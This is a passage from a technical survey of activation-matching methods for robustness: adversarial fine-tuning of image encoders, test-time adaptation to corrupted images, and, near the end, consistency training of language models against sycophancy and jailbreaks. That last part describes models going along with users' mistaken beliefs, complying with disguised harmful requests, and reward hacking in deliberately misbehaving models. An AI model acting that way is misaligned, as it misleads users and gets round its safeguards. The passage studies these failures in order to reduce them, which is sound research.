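FARE trains only on a matching loss, so the weight of that loss hardly matters. If the encoder also trains on a task, engineers have to decide how strongly to anchor it to the original encoder. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) tested several anchoring weights in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*. Their method, ARAFT, is for systems that identify where a photograph was taken by finding the most similar images in a database.

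The original systems, SuperVLAD and BoQ, build on DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels, and describe each image with a unit-length vector. ARAFT trains the whole network with three losses: the original training loss on clean images, a ranking loss that keeps an attacked photograph closer to another picture of the same place than to pictures of other places, and FARE's matching loss as the anchor. ARAFT uses only the final output and has no correctness filter.

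Kira and colleagues measured the share of photographs for which the nearest database image showed the right place. The robust score is the average of this share under attacks at 2/255 and 4/255. They allowed a loss of at most five points on clean photographs and picked the most robust saved version, or checkpoint, within that limit. Short runs of 12 epochs with SuperVLAD gave these results:

| Anchor weight | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
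|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust score | No checkpoint within the limit | 4.75 | 35.38 | 30.70 |
| Clean loss, points | – | 3.25 | 4.25 | 3.40 |

The score rises at first because the anchor slows the drop in clean accuracy. The ranking loss allows any arrangement of the vectors that puts the right place first on the training data, even one that damages other comparisons. With a weak anchor, a run probably exceeds the five-point limit before it becomes robust. The attack budget also starts small and increases over the first epochs, as Ngnawé and colleagues recommend, so an early checkpoint has trained only on weak attacks. This would explain the score of 4.75 at weight 0.1.

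At weight 10, the anchor outweighs the ranking loss, so training mainly pushes the model to reproduce the original vector, including details that don't affect which place comes first and that may be hard to compute robustly. The chosen checkpoint also lost only 3.40 points of clean accuracy, less than the allowance.

Without the five-point limit, the anchor reduced robustness. A full-length run without an anchor reached a robust score of 50.8 and lost 11.1 points of clean accuracy, while runs with an anchor weight of 1 and the same ranking target scored 42.1. Kira and colleagues then changed the ranking target to the least similar picture of the same place, which raised the score at weight 1 to 47.3. Doubling the weight lowered the score to 44.3 and reduced the loss of clean accuracy from 4.6 to 3.7 points. The best weight therefore depends on how much clean accuracy one is willing to lose.

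The best weight also depends on the other losses. For vectors of length 1, squared Euclidean distance is twice the angular distance, so ARAFT's weight of 1 corresponds to a weight of 2 in ARREST's loss, for which Suzuki and colleagues used 50. The short runs tested only four widely spaced weights, so the best weight could be anywhere between 0.1 and 10.

On the test sets, SuperVLAD with ARAFT averaged 71.9% on clean photographs and 22.8% under attack at 4/255. Ordinary adversarial training, without an anchor, averaged 61.7% on clean photographs and 32.0% under the same attack at its most robust checkpoint. The two were almost equally robust at 2/255.

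The anchor worked less well on unfamiliar kinds of photograph. On clean images, ARAFT lost 1.6 points on Pitts30k, a set of city photographs, but 21.1 on SPED and 17.0 on Nordland, where seasons and lighting change a lot. Fine-tuning without attacks lowered scores on those two datasets by only 1.8 and 6.5 points, so most of the loss came with the robustness training. Since the anchor needs no labels, Kira and colleagues suggest also applying it to unlabelled images from the place where the system will be used. The same remedy might help FARE with satellite images.

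### What can replace the correctness filter

FARE, the speech method and ARAFT take a target from every clean input. The original CLIP classifies 74.9% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. If its accuracy on the 1.2 million training images is similar, about 300,000 of FARE's targets lead to the wrong ImageNet class.

FARE has no task loss that could correct the original CLIP's mistakes, and this limits FARE's accuracy. After training at 2/255, FARE had 74.2% clean accuracy on ImageNet, just below the original CLIP, while TeCoA, which used the labels, reached 80.2%.

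The simplest replacement for the filter is zero-shot correctness, which keeps an image only if CLIP picks the right class from a list of text prompts. This requires labels again and ties the filter to one list of classes. If CLIP mistakes a husky for a malamute, the image's embedding is wrong for classifying dog breeds but right for separating dogs from cats. A filter that uses a list of breeds would discard the image for both tasks.

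Filtering also discards more in FARE than in ARREST. If ARREST dropped an image's target, it could still train on the attacked image with its label. FARE has no other loss, so an image without a target drops out of training completely. Using TeCoA's loss for the rejected images would avoid this, but again only for the classes on the list.

Captions are a less restrictive check. With web data like AdvFLYP's, one could keep an image only if its clean embedding is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. But web captions are often vague or wrong, so this filter would sometimes reject a good embedding. In place recognition, engineers can check more directly by testing whether the original system finds the right place for the clean photograph.

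Once a classifier is trained, its confidence can be computed without labels. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) combines two adversarially trained encoders with one trained only on clean data. At test time it relies on either the adversarially trained pair or the clean encoder, whichever is more confident about the input. Confidence could also be used to weight matching targets, but networks are often confident when they are wrong, as Xiao and colleagues found. Each classifier is also specific to one task, so its confidence may not show whether the embedding is good for another.

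Schlarmann and colleagues, Mousavi and colleagues, and Kira and colleagues didn't test a filter, so the effect of leaving it out is unknown. Leaving it out probably does little harm on tasks the original encoder already does well. On tasks the encoder does poorly, unfiltered matching also preserves its errors. The original CLIP identified only 31.8% of the aircraft models in one of the 13 datasets, and FARE trained at 2/255 identified 26.7%.

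## Corrupted inputs at deployment

The methods for attacked images mostly learn from pairs of a clean input and its perturbed version. When a car's camera photographs a foggy road, there is no clear photograph of the same moment to pair with it. Engineers who want to correct the activations therefore have to use information about clean activations collected before deployment. Adjusting a trained model to unlabelled inputs while it is in use is called test-time adaptation.

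Suppose a layer outputs two numbers. On clean images, it outputs $(-1, 0)$ for cats and $(1, 0)$ for dogs, so the first number separates the classes and the second is always zero. Fog adds $(0.6, 0.8)$ to every activation, which moves cats to $(-0.4, 0.8)$ and dogs to $(1.6, 0.8)$.

Drift-TTA (Sabour et al.) matches individual activations. Before deployment, it compares each clean image with an artificially corrupted copy and learns to subtract $(0.6, 0.8)$.

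*ActMAD* (Mirza, Jané Soneira and colleagues, 2022) matches activation statistics instead. The average clean activation is $(0, 0)$, and the average over a foggy batch with equally many cats and dogs is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Moving the average back to $(0, 0)$ recovers both classes without requiring a fog-free version of any image.

*Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2022) learns the surface that clean activations lie on, which in this example is the horizontal axis. Moving a foggy activation to the nearest point on the surface removes the vertical shift of 0.8 but leaves the horizontal shift of 0.6, so cats end up at $(-0.4, 0)$ and dogs at $(1.6, 0)$.

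### Drift-TTA

Drift-TTA freezes a vision transformer's weights and adds rank-4 adapters (LoRA) to every block. ViT-B/16 gets three adapters in each of its 12 blocks, which add about 440,000 trainable parameters, or half a percent of the network's total. CLIP's image encoder gets two adapters per block. One of the two matrices in each adapter starts at zero, so the adapted model initially produces the same outputs as the original.

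The target for each block is its activation averaged over the image patches, $h_\ell$. For a clean image $x$ and a corrupted copy $x'$, the alignment loss is

$$\sum_{\ell} \big\|h_\ell^{\theta}(x') - h_\ell^{0}(x)\big\|_2^2 \;+\; \big\|z^{\theta}(x') - z^{0}(x)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $z$ is the list of final class scores. All blocks have the same weight. Sabour and colleagues add the size penalty on the adapters with a weight of 0.001, and the clean-input penalty, which they call the quietness loss, with a weight of 0.05. Training used only 2,000 images for the CIFAR benchmarks and 3,000 for ImageNet, about three per class, and no labels. Drift-TTA therefore takes its targets from the model's own activations, matches several layers and uses them in training, but has no correctness filter.

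A second version works without clean images. It makes a corrupted image worse and trains the adapters to undo the extra damage. In the example, denser fog might move the foggy cat's activation from $(-0.4, 0.8)$ to $(-0.1, 1.2)$, so the adapters learn to subtract $(0.3, 0.4)$. Subtracting this from the original foggy cat's activation at deployment gives $(-0.7, 0.4)$, halfway back to the clean activation.

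The method assumes that the extra corruption moves activations further in the same direction. For random corruptions such as noise, Sabour and colleagues therefore keep the same pattern where possible and strengthen it.

In this version, the cleanest image available is the foggy one, so the quietness loss penalizes the adapters for changing the kind of input they should correct at deployment. This loss has one-twentieth the weight of the alignment loss, so it probably interferes with the correction only slightly.

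The online version also adjusts the strength of the correction during use. It multiplies each adapter's output by a number called a gate, which starts at 1. ViT-B/16 has 36 gates and CLIP has 24. For each batch of test images, the method adjusts the gates by gradient descent to reduce the entropy of the predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes. It then classifies the batch and resets the gates. The procedure also works on a single image.

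### Drift-TTA's results

For each of the 15 corruptions, Sabour and colleagues trained a separate set of adapters on the other 14 at all five severities, then tested it on the one left out. The table shows average accuracy on CIFAR-100-C at severity 5. PEA is from *Architecture-Agnostic Test-Time Adaptation via Backprop-Free Embedding Alignment* (Ma, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), and BITTA is an entropy-based method for CLIP.

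| Method | ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 61.6% | 35.8% |
| Best earlier method | 75.7% (PEA) | 42.6% (BITTA) |
| Drift-TTA online, without clean images | 74.9% | 47.4% |
| Drift-TTA online, with clean images | 78.2% | 48.8% |

Drift-TTA's lead over PEA is uncertain. All the Drift-TTA results come from a single random seed, and they are expected to vary by about 0.3 points between runs. The 78.2% comes from 2,000 test images, while the version without clean images was tested on 10,000. Ma and colleagues also report 77.0% for PEA when it averages its predictions over several altered copies of each image, a version that Sabour and colleagues left out.

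Most of Drift-TTA's advantage over PEA comes from noise. On Gaussian noise, Drift-TTA with clean images raised the ViT's accuracy from 42.0% to 77.3%, while PEA reached only 62.1%. PEA did better on fog (82.1% against 75.2%) and reduced contrast (86.4% against 75.1%). Leaving one corruption out of training is a mild test when similar ones stay in, and the adapters tested on Gaussian noise had trained on two other kinds of noise.

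A further experiment shows how much this matters. Sabour and colleagues trained one set of adapters on all 15 corruptions and tested it on four others that come with the benchmark. The table gives the ViT's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C, with fixed adapters trained on clean images:

| Method | Speckle noise | Gaussian blur | Spatter | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.8% | 70.6% | 85.3% | 80.7% |
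| PEA | 64.3% | 80.9% | 87.3% | 85.5% |
| Drift-TTA | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 81.8% |

Drift-TTA gained 42 points on speckle noise and 14 on Gaussian blur, both of which closely resemble corruptions in its training set. It gained only about one point on each of the other two corruptions, where PEA did better. The unadapted model already did well on those two, so there was less to gain, but the adapters seem to have learned corrections for noise and blur more than a general way to restore clean activations.

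On ImageNet-C, Drift-TTA raised the ViT's accuracy from 55.5% to 60.7% with clean images and 60.2% without them, but PEA reached 64.5%. Three training images per class may be too few for a dataset this varied.

Calibration is also mixed. A model is well calibrated if it is right on about 80% of the images to which it gives 80% confidence. Expected calibration error measures the average gap, after sorting predictions into 15 groups by confidence:

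| Method | ViT, CIFAR-100-C | ViT, ImageNet-C | CLIP, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 10.10% | 11.54% | 4.12% |
| PEA (ViT) or BITTA (CLIP) | 18.00% | 33.44% | 18.04% |
| Drift-TTA, fixed adapters | 8.47% | 17.82% | 4.51% |
| Drift-TTA, with gates | 8.06% | 13.03% | 12.89% |

These are the results with clean images. Sabour and colleagues emphasize that Drift-TTA is much better calibrated than the earlier methods, but on ImageNet-C it is worse than the unadapted model. For CLIP, the gates nearly tripled the error of the fixed adapters. Lowering entropy makes predictions more confident without checking whether they are correct, as Sabour and colleagues point out about earlier methods.

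The gates may also explain Drift-TTA's worst result. Without clean images, the ViT's accuracy on impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white, fell from 54.1% to 45.3% on CIFAR-100-C. The calibration error on this noise was 24.9% with gates and 12.5% with fixed adapters, so the gates seem to have increased confidence in wrong answers. CLIP's accuracy on impulse noise rose from 25.3% to 36.9%, so the training method doesn't always fail on this corruption.

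### Activation drift and a bound on it

The case for Drift-TTA depends on error rates rising with the gap between clean and corrupted activations. Sabour and colleagues checked this on the unadapted ViT by measuring drift, which is the average distance between clean and corrupted activations, divided by the typical length of a clean activation at the same layer. Across the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-100-C, the correlation between drift and error rate was 0.73.

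Severe corruptions increase both drift and errors, which could produce a correlation by itself. Subtracting the average for each severity still left a correlation of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.83). On ImageNet-C, it was 0.53 (0.19 to 0.77). This is fairly good evidence that drift helps predict which corruptions are harmful, but it doesn't show that training a model to reduce drift reduces errors by a corresponding amount.

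They also derive a bound on how much worse the match can get when the corruption changes. Let $r$ be one long vector of all the remaining differences between the adapted model's activations and their targets, including the final scores and the clean-input terms. Let $R_{\text{off}}$ be the average of $\|r\|^2$ on the data used before deployment, and $R_{\text{te}}$ its average on test data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\kappa$ measures how much the distribution of $r$ has changed between the two. For every $\eta > 0$ for which the average below is finite,

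$$R_{\text{te}} \;\le\; R_{\text{off}} + \frac{1}{\eta}\Big(\kappa + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{off}}\big[e^{\eta(\|r\|^2 - R_{\text{off}})}\big]\Big).$$

The exponential heavily weights rare, very large mismatches. If the offline data contain any of these, a modest change in the distribution can make them common, so the bound has to allow for a large increase.

To get an explicit formula, Sabour and colleagues assume that the $d$ entries of $r$ are independent on the offline data and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The bound becomes

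$$R_{\text{te}} \;\le\; R_{\text{off}} + 2\sigma^2\big(\sqrt{d\kappa} + \kappa\big).$$

Under this assumption $R_{\text{off}} = d\sigma^2$, so dividing by it gives

$$\frac{R_{\text{te}}}{R_{\text{off}}} \;\le\; 1 + 2\Big(\sqrt{\kappa/d} + \kappa/d\Big).$$

If a new corruption doubles the variance of every entry and changes nothing else, then $\kappa = \tfrac{d}{2}(1 - \ln 2) \approx 0.153d$, and the bound allows the mismatch to grow by a factor of 2.09, close to the actual factor of 2.

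Real mismatches won't fully satisfy the assumption. An error in one block carries over into the next, which makes the entries dependent, and the adapters may leave a systematic error with a nonzero mean. A more general version of the bound allows for both but still requires a normal distribution.

The larger practical problem is that engineers can't compute $\kappa$ for a new corruption without clean versions of the test images. The bound explains why Drift-TTA should work on corruptions similar to those in training, but engineers can't use it to detect unfamiliar ones in the camera's images.

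The bound also covers only fixed adapters and doesn't directly measure accuracy, as Sabour and colleagues acknowledge. For the version trained without clean images, it concerns the distance to a less corrupted image's activations, so a small value doesn't mean that the activations are close to clean ones.

### ActMAD and stored statistics

ActMAD needs no corrupted training images. Before deployment, engineers run the original network on its training data and record the mean $\hat\mu_\ell$ and variance $\hat\sigma_\ell^2$ of each activation in a set of layers $S$. During use, ActMAD computes the same statistics for each batch $B$ of test images and takes one gradient step on

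$$\sum_{\ell \in S} \Big( \big\|\mu_\ell(B;\theta) - \hat\mu_\ell\big\|_1 + \big\|\sigma_\ell^2(B;\theta) - \hat\sigma_\ell^2\big\|_1 \Big),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. The step can change all the network's weights, and the changes carry over to the next batch.

ActMAD doesn't need a clean version of a foggy photograph because its stored averages aren't tied to any particular image. But matching averages constrains the activations less than matching them image by image. If a corruption moved every cat to $(1, 0)$ and every dog to $(-1, 0)$, a balanced batch would have exactly the right mean and variance even though the network would get every image wrong. A loss that compares individual activations would be large in this case.

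ActMAD reduces this ambiguity by keeping separate statistics for each position in the image. In a road scene, the lower part of the image mostly shows asphalt and cars and the upper part mostly trees and sky, so a single average would mix them. This takes more storage. Keeping a mean and variance for each of the 65,536 entries in the early ResNet-18 layer takes 131,072 numbers, compared with 128 for one mean and variance per channel across the layer's 64 channels.

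Mirza and colleagues tested these choices on CIFAR-10-C and on KITTI, a collection of street scenes to which they added artificial fog. On KITTI, the network had to locate cars, pedestrians and other road users, and was scored by mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version | CIFAR-10-C, accuracy | KITTI in fog, score |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 19.6 |
| ActMAD | 89.6% | 47.7 |
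| Last layer only | 87.7% | 36.0 |
| One average per channel | 88.5% | 38.6 |
| Higher-order statistics | 89.5% | 41.2 |
| Only scale and shift parameters updated | 89.4% | 45.2 |

Matching several layers and keeping positions separate both matter much more for the street scenes than for CIFAR-10, whose images have a less regular layout. Plain means and variances work better than higher-order statistics on KITTI, probably because the batch size is only 30 and higher-order statistics need more data to estimate reliably.

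On CIFAR-100-C, ActMAD raised the accuracy of a small WideResNet from 53.3% to 65.4%. Tent, which lowers entropy by adjusting scale and shift parameters, reached 64.7%. On ImageNet-C, ActMAD raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 13.8% to 34.0%. Adding ActMAD to EATA, a stronger entropy-based method, raised accuracy from 35.1% to 37.3%, so activation statistics and entropy provide partly different information.

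### When class proportions change

ActMAD assumes that the test images differ from the training images in appearance but not in content. Suppose a foggy batch contains nine dogs and one cat, and its average activation is $(1.4, 0.8)$. Fog accounts for $(0.6, 0.8)$ of this, and the remaining $(0.8, 0)$ comes only from the large number of dogs.

Moving the average to $(0, 0)$ removes both parts. The dogs end up at $(0.2, 0)$, much closer to the boundary between the classes than their clean-image position of $(1, 0)$. If all ten images showed dogs, they would end up exactly on the boundary, and the variance term would also penalize the network for giving ten similar dogs similar activations. ActMAD changes the weights instead of subtracting a fixed vector, so it may not produce exactly this shift, but changes of this kind lower its loss.

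Mirza and colleagues' closest test simulated a car stopping in the rain, which made the detector adapt to the same batch repeatedly. Performance fell slightly during the stops and recovered quickly afterwards. They suggest adapting only to batches that are varied enough. But a short stop is a mild case, and a camera fixed on a motorway would see a different mix of objects for as long as it runs.

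Small batches have the same problem when there are many classes. A batch of 128 ImageNet images can include at most 128 of the 1,000 classes. When Mirza and colleagues reduced the batch size to 10, ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 34.0% to 27.2%, still well above the 13.8% without adaptation.

Keeping separate statistics for each class avoids the problem in principle. CFA, an earlier method, does this and was 0.1 points more accurate than ActMAD on ImageNet-C. But the classes of the test images are unknown, so such a method has to rely on the model's predictions. It also doesn't apply to tasks such as object detection.

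In *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025) model each class's features as a Gaussian with its own mean. All the Gaussians share one covariance matrix, so the method can update them by formula, without gradients. They acknowledge that a single Gaussian may fit a class poorly if its images form several distinct groups.

### PEA

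PEA also uses stored statistics, but it corrects the activations directly without changing the weights. Ma and colleagues found that corruption shifts, scales, and rotates the distribution of activations in a layer. Means and variances describe the shift and scaling, but rotation changes the correlations between activations, so PEA stores a mean vector $\mu_s$ and a full covariance matrix $\Sigma_s$ for every block. These statistics take up about 30 megabytes for ViT-B/16, and a tenth of the training data is enough to estimate them.

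Every batch goes through the network twice. The first pass measures how far each block's mean and variance are from the stored ones. PEA rescales these distances so that the block with the smallest shift gets a weight $w$ of 0 and the one with the largest gets 1. During the second pass, it transforms the activations $F$ of each block and mixes the result with the original:

$$Y = (F - \mu_t)\,\Sigma_t^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_s^{1/2} + \mu_s, \qquad F' = (1-w)F + wY.$$

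Here $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ are the current statistics of the test data. Multiplying by $\Sigma_t^{-1/2}$ removes the correlations in the test activations, and multiplying by $\Sigma_s^{1/2}$ restores the correlations found in clean activations. Because the weights depend only on how the blocks compare with each other, one block always gets the full correction, even on clean images. This does little harm if the estimated statistics are accurate, since the correction for clean images is then close to zero.

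The estimates are the weak point, as the ablation with ViT-B/16 shows:

| Version | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 61.6% | 55.5% |
| Full alignment at every block | 67.0% | 25.2% |
| + weights for each block | 68.3% | 52.9% |
| + running averages of the statistics | 75.7% | 64.5% |
| + altered copies of each image | 77.0% | 66.5% |

On ImageNet-C, full alignment based on one batch of 64 images cut accuracy by more than half. PEA beat the unadapted model only after Ma and colleagues replaced the batch statistics with a running average over earlier batches. If the model's entropy jumps, which suggests a new kind of corruption, PEA discards the average and starts a new one from the current batch.

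A running average also helps when single batches have unusual class proportions, but only if the stream as a whole is balanced. When Ma and colleagues shuffled all 15 corruptions together, so that no single set of statistics fitted every image in a batch, the ViT's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C was 72.0%, still ten points higher than without adaptation.

PEA needs much less memory than methods that compute gradients. With ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C, it used 887 megabytes, compared with 858 for the unadapted model and 6,108 for Tent. It took 0.31 seconds per batch, the same as Tent, while the unadapted model took 0.18. On a small device with 3.5 gigabytes of usable memory, most of the gradient-based methods wouldn't run.

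Neither paper directly compares PEA with ActMAD. ActMAD raised the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C from 51.0% to 63.1%, and PEA raised it from 55.5% to 64.5%. These figures don't show which method is better, because the starting networks differed and PEA was run on all the corruptions in sequence.

Other recent methods try not to depend on batches. *LeanTTA* (2025) describes a method that adapts to each input separately and then resets, so neither the batch size nor earlier inputs affect the result. *Efficient Edge Test-Time Adaptation via Latent Feature Coordinate Correction* (2025) introduces TED, which adjusts a single short vector for each input. The vector moves the features only within a low-dimensional space of their main directions of variation, which is similar to the learned surface of Chen and colleagues.

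### Closed-loop control

Chen and colleagues borrow their method from control theory, where a controller measures a system's state and corrects it while the system runs. Here the system is the network and each layer is a time step. At each controlled layer, an autoencoder (a small network that compresses an activation, then reconstructs it) learns to reproduce clean activations. An activation $a$ lies near the clean surface if its reconstruction $E_\ell(a)$ is close to $a$. A large reconstruction error means something has pushed the activation away from that surface.

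For a new input, the controller adds a correction $u_\ell$ to each activation before the next layer processes it. It chooses all the corrections together by solving

$$\min_{u_0, \dots, u_{L-1}} \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \Big( \tfrac12 \big\|E_\ell(a_\ell + u_\ell) - (a_\ell + u_\ell)\big\|_2^2 + \tfrac{c}{2}\|u_\ell\|_2^2 \Big), \qquad a_{\ell+1} = \phi_{\ell+1}(a_\ell + u_\ell).$$

The first term is the distance from the surface after the correction, and the second keeps the corrections small. The objective contains no classification loss because the correct label is unknown at deployment.

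With one layer and a flat surface, the best correction for an activation at height $h$ above the surface is $-h/(1+c)$. This leaves a height of $\alpha h$, where $\alpha = c/(1+c)$. Chen and colleagues use $c = 0.001$, so the correction removes 99.9% of the height.

### What the control guarantees

The guarantee concerns the distance between the corrected activation $\bar a_t$ and the clean activation $a_t$ after $t$ layers. Chen and colleagues split the perturbation of the input into a part $z^{\parallel}$ along the surface and a part $z^{\perp}$ perpendicular to it. If every layer is linear and preserves distances,

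$$\|\bar a_t - a_t\|_2^2 = \alpha^{2t}\,\|z^{\perp}\|_2^2 + \|z^{\parallel}\|_2^2.$$

The perpendicular part shrinks by a factor of $\alpha$ at each layer and soon disappears, but the part along the surface, which is the remaining shift of 0.6 in the fog example, does not change. If fog had moved the cats by 1.2 in that direction, they would have ended up at $(0.2, 0)$, on the dogs' side, and the control would have treated this as a normal activation.

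For other linear layers, the result is an upper bound that also depends on how much the layers stretch and distort distances. Nonlinear layers and curved surfaces add an error that grows with the square of the perturbation's size, and the bound then holds only for small enough perturbations. Chen and colleagues assume throughout that the clean activations lie on the surface, so their analysis doesn't cover a poorly trained autoencoder.

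A second result explains why removing the perpendicular part can help. Suppose the surface is flat, with $r$ dimensions in a $d$-dimensional space, and the classifier is linear with a randomly chosen boundary. On average, the smallest perturbation that changes the answer is then at most $\sqrt{r/d}$ times as large as the smallest one along the surface. With $r = 30$ and $d = 3{,}072$, this bound is about 0.1, so an attacker who can no longer use perpendicular directions needs a much larger perturbation. A trained classifier's boundary isn't random, so the benefit in a real network could be quite different.

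### Cost and results of closed-loop control

Solving the control problem makes every prediction slower. The controller runs the network forward, passes information back from the last layer to the first, improves the corrections and repeats. A simple version with $n$ updates takes roughly $n$ times as long as a normal prediction, which Chen and colleagues consider too slow for real use. Their faster solver improves each layer's correction several times during a single backward pass. In their experiments, it used three rounds of ten updates per layer.

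The main experiments tested adversarial attacks, not noise or fog. The attacker had full access to the original network but didn't know about the control. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack without and with the control, at 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for Tiny-ImageNet.

| Network and dataset | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, normal training | 94.7% → 92.8% | 0% → 63.9% |
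| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, TRADES | 82.4% → 87.5% | 48.7% → 66.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100, TRADES | 57.0% → 56.8% | 25.0% → 30.8% |
| EfficientNet-b0, Tiny-ImageNet, normal training | 57.7% → 59.9% | 0.2% → 46.1% |

All the CIFAR-10 networks, whether normally or adversarially trained, used the same set of autoencoders. Accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the autoencoders. With a less suitable one, the normally trained ResNet-18 had only 83.0% clean accuracy and 40.3% under attack. The gains were also smaller on CIFAR-100, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning a good surface for a hundred classes.

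Like corruptions, the attacks in these tests are not adapted to the control. But fog changes an image far more than 8/255 per pixel, and the guarantee holds only for small perturbations. Random noise probably moves activations mostly off the surface, and the control can remove that part of the shift. A foggy photograph still looks like an ordinary photograph, so much of its shift may lie along the surface. These results are therefore weak evidence that the control would do well on a benchmark such as CIFAR-10-C.

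### Storage, weights and correctness filters

The methods differ in what engineers have to prepare and in what changes during use:

| Method | What it stores | What changes during use | Needs a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift-TTA | Trained adapters | Nothing, or the gates, which it resets after each batch | No |
| ActMAD | Mean and variance of each activation | All the network's weights | Yes |
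| PEA | Mean and covariance for each block | Activations and running averages | Yes, but small ones work |
| Closed-loop control | Autoencoders | Activations | No |

Changing the weights is riskier than changing the activations, because a bad update affects every later input. In tests where the weather went from clear to fog, snow and rain and back to clear, ActMAD showed no lasting damage, and the detector did at least as well at the end as at the start. Drift-TTA avoids this risk by resetting its gates, but engineers have to guess the likely corruptions in advance, which ActMAD, PEA and closed-loop control don't require.

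None of the four has a correctness filter. Adding one would be simplest for Drift-TTA with clean images, because each target belongs to one image and engineers could remove that target without affecting the others. Engineers would need labels, though, and as with FARE, a rejected image would drop out of training completely.

A filter might matter most in the version without clean images, which takes its targets from corrupted ones. At severity 5, the unadapted ViT misclassifies 38.4% of CIFAR-100-C, so many of those targets lead to the wrong answer. But engineers without clean images will often also lack the labels needed to filter by correctness.

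For ActMAD and PEA, engineers could compute the stored statistics from correctly classified images only, as SafetyCage does for its alarms. This would create a mismatch even on clean images. Suppose an activation averages 1 on the 90% of images that the network gets right and $-1$ on the rest. The filtered target would be 1, but an ordinary clean batch would average about 0.8, so adaptation would correct for a corruption that isn't there. Filtering the test batch in the same way would require knowing which of its predictions are right.

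Closed-loop control could train its autoencoders only on correctly classified images. Chen and colleagues already use labels for a similar purpose by training the autoencoders on both the reconstruction error and the network's classification loss. However, the surface could then have gaps where the difficult images belong, and the control would push a difficult but undamaged image towards the nearest easy one, which might belong to a different class.

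## Language models: matching plain and altered prompts

A language model can answer a question well but answer it badly when someone adds text around it. If a user mentions a mistaken belief, the model may go along with it, which is called sycophancy. If someone disguises a harmful request with surrounding text, which is called a jailbreak, the model may comply when it would normally refuse. In both cases, the plain prompt is the clean input and the altered prompt is the perturbed input.

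A plain prompt often has no single correct answer, so an example counts as "correct" if the model behaved well on the plain prompt, for instance by refusing a harmful request. Unlike adversarial noise or fog, text added to a prompt can contain information the model should use.

### Activation consistency training

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied activation matching to this problem through activation consistency training (ACT). ACT runs the original model on the plain prompt and trains the adapted model to produce the same activations on the altered prompt.

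A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token at every layer. ACT matches the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. If $h_{t,\ell}$ is this vector for token $t$ after layer $\ell$, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{|T|\,L}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big\|h^{\theta}_{t,\ell}(x') - \mathrm{sg}\big[h^{0}_{t,\ell}(x)\big]\big\|_2^2.$$

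This is the general matching loss with a frozen reference and equal weights for all $L$ layers. $T$ is the longest run of tokens that both prompts end with. ACT has no task loss and never trains on the model's responses.

Suppose the plain prompt is "Which planet is largest?" and the altered prompt is "I think it's Saturn. Which planet is largest?" Each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the remark about Saturn can affect the activations of the question's words in the altered prompt. ACT trains the model to give these words the same activations they have in the plain prompt.

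If the remark comes after the question, the words of the question already have identical activations in both prompts, and the only shared tokens it can affect are the formatting markers at the end. Irpan and colleagues always had at least one token to match, because all their prompts end with the same marker. ACT still reduced jailbreaks that add text at the end, though Irpan and colleagues say it is less effective there because it matches so few tokens.

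In early experiments they tried matching every position, and training diverged. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that the remark's tokens have no counterpart in the plain prompt, so matching by position pairs them with padding or unrelated words. In the early layers, a token's activation mostly reflects the token itself, so the model could match these targets only by losing its ability to tell words apart.

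### The filter for well-handled prompts

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues started from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and altered each request in several ways. They kept a pair only if the model refused the plain request and answered the altered one. This left between 830 and 1,330 pairs, depending on how readily the original model refused.

Requiring a refusal on the plain prompt works like the correctness filter for classifiers, but checks for good behaviour instead of the right label. Requiring an answer to the altered prompt removes pairs in which the model already handles both prompts well. With this filter, ACT has all four recurring features: it takes its targets from the model's own activations, matches several layers, keeps only examples whose plain prompt the model handles well, and uses the targets in training.

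The sycophancy experiments don't seem to have used such a filter. Irpan and colleagues contrast their approach with an earlier one that doesn't enforce consistency on questions the model gets wrong, which implies that theirs does. On those questions, ACT trains the model to keep its own wrong answer when the user suggests a different wrong one.

They warn that without a filter, consistency training can make a model consistently unsafe. Suppose a model complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests in their plain form. Unfiltered ACT would use the model's activations on those 20 requests as targets and train it to comply with the altered versions too, including any it had refused.

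Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested consistency training when the original model is badly behaved. They fine-tuned 108 models to misbehave in various ways and applied seven consistency methods, including ACT. The training reduced reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task, more often than it increased it. However, it increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it, with only 12% to 42% of runs showing a reduction, depending on the method.

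Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to remove bad behaviour that varies between prompts and reinforce bad behaviour that is stable. This is only partly evidence about activation matching, because six of their seven methods train on text the model generates and only ACT matches activations. It still shows that the warning about consistently bad models is a practical concern.

### Patching in clean activations

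Before training, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching activations would help by using activation patching, which copies activations recorded during one run of a model into another run. They recorded activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on plain questions and inserted them while the model processed versions of the same questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer.

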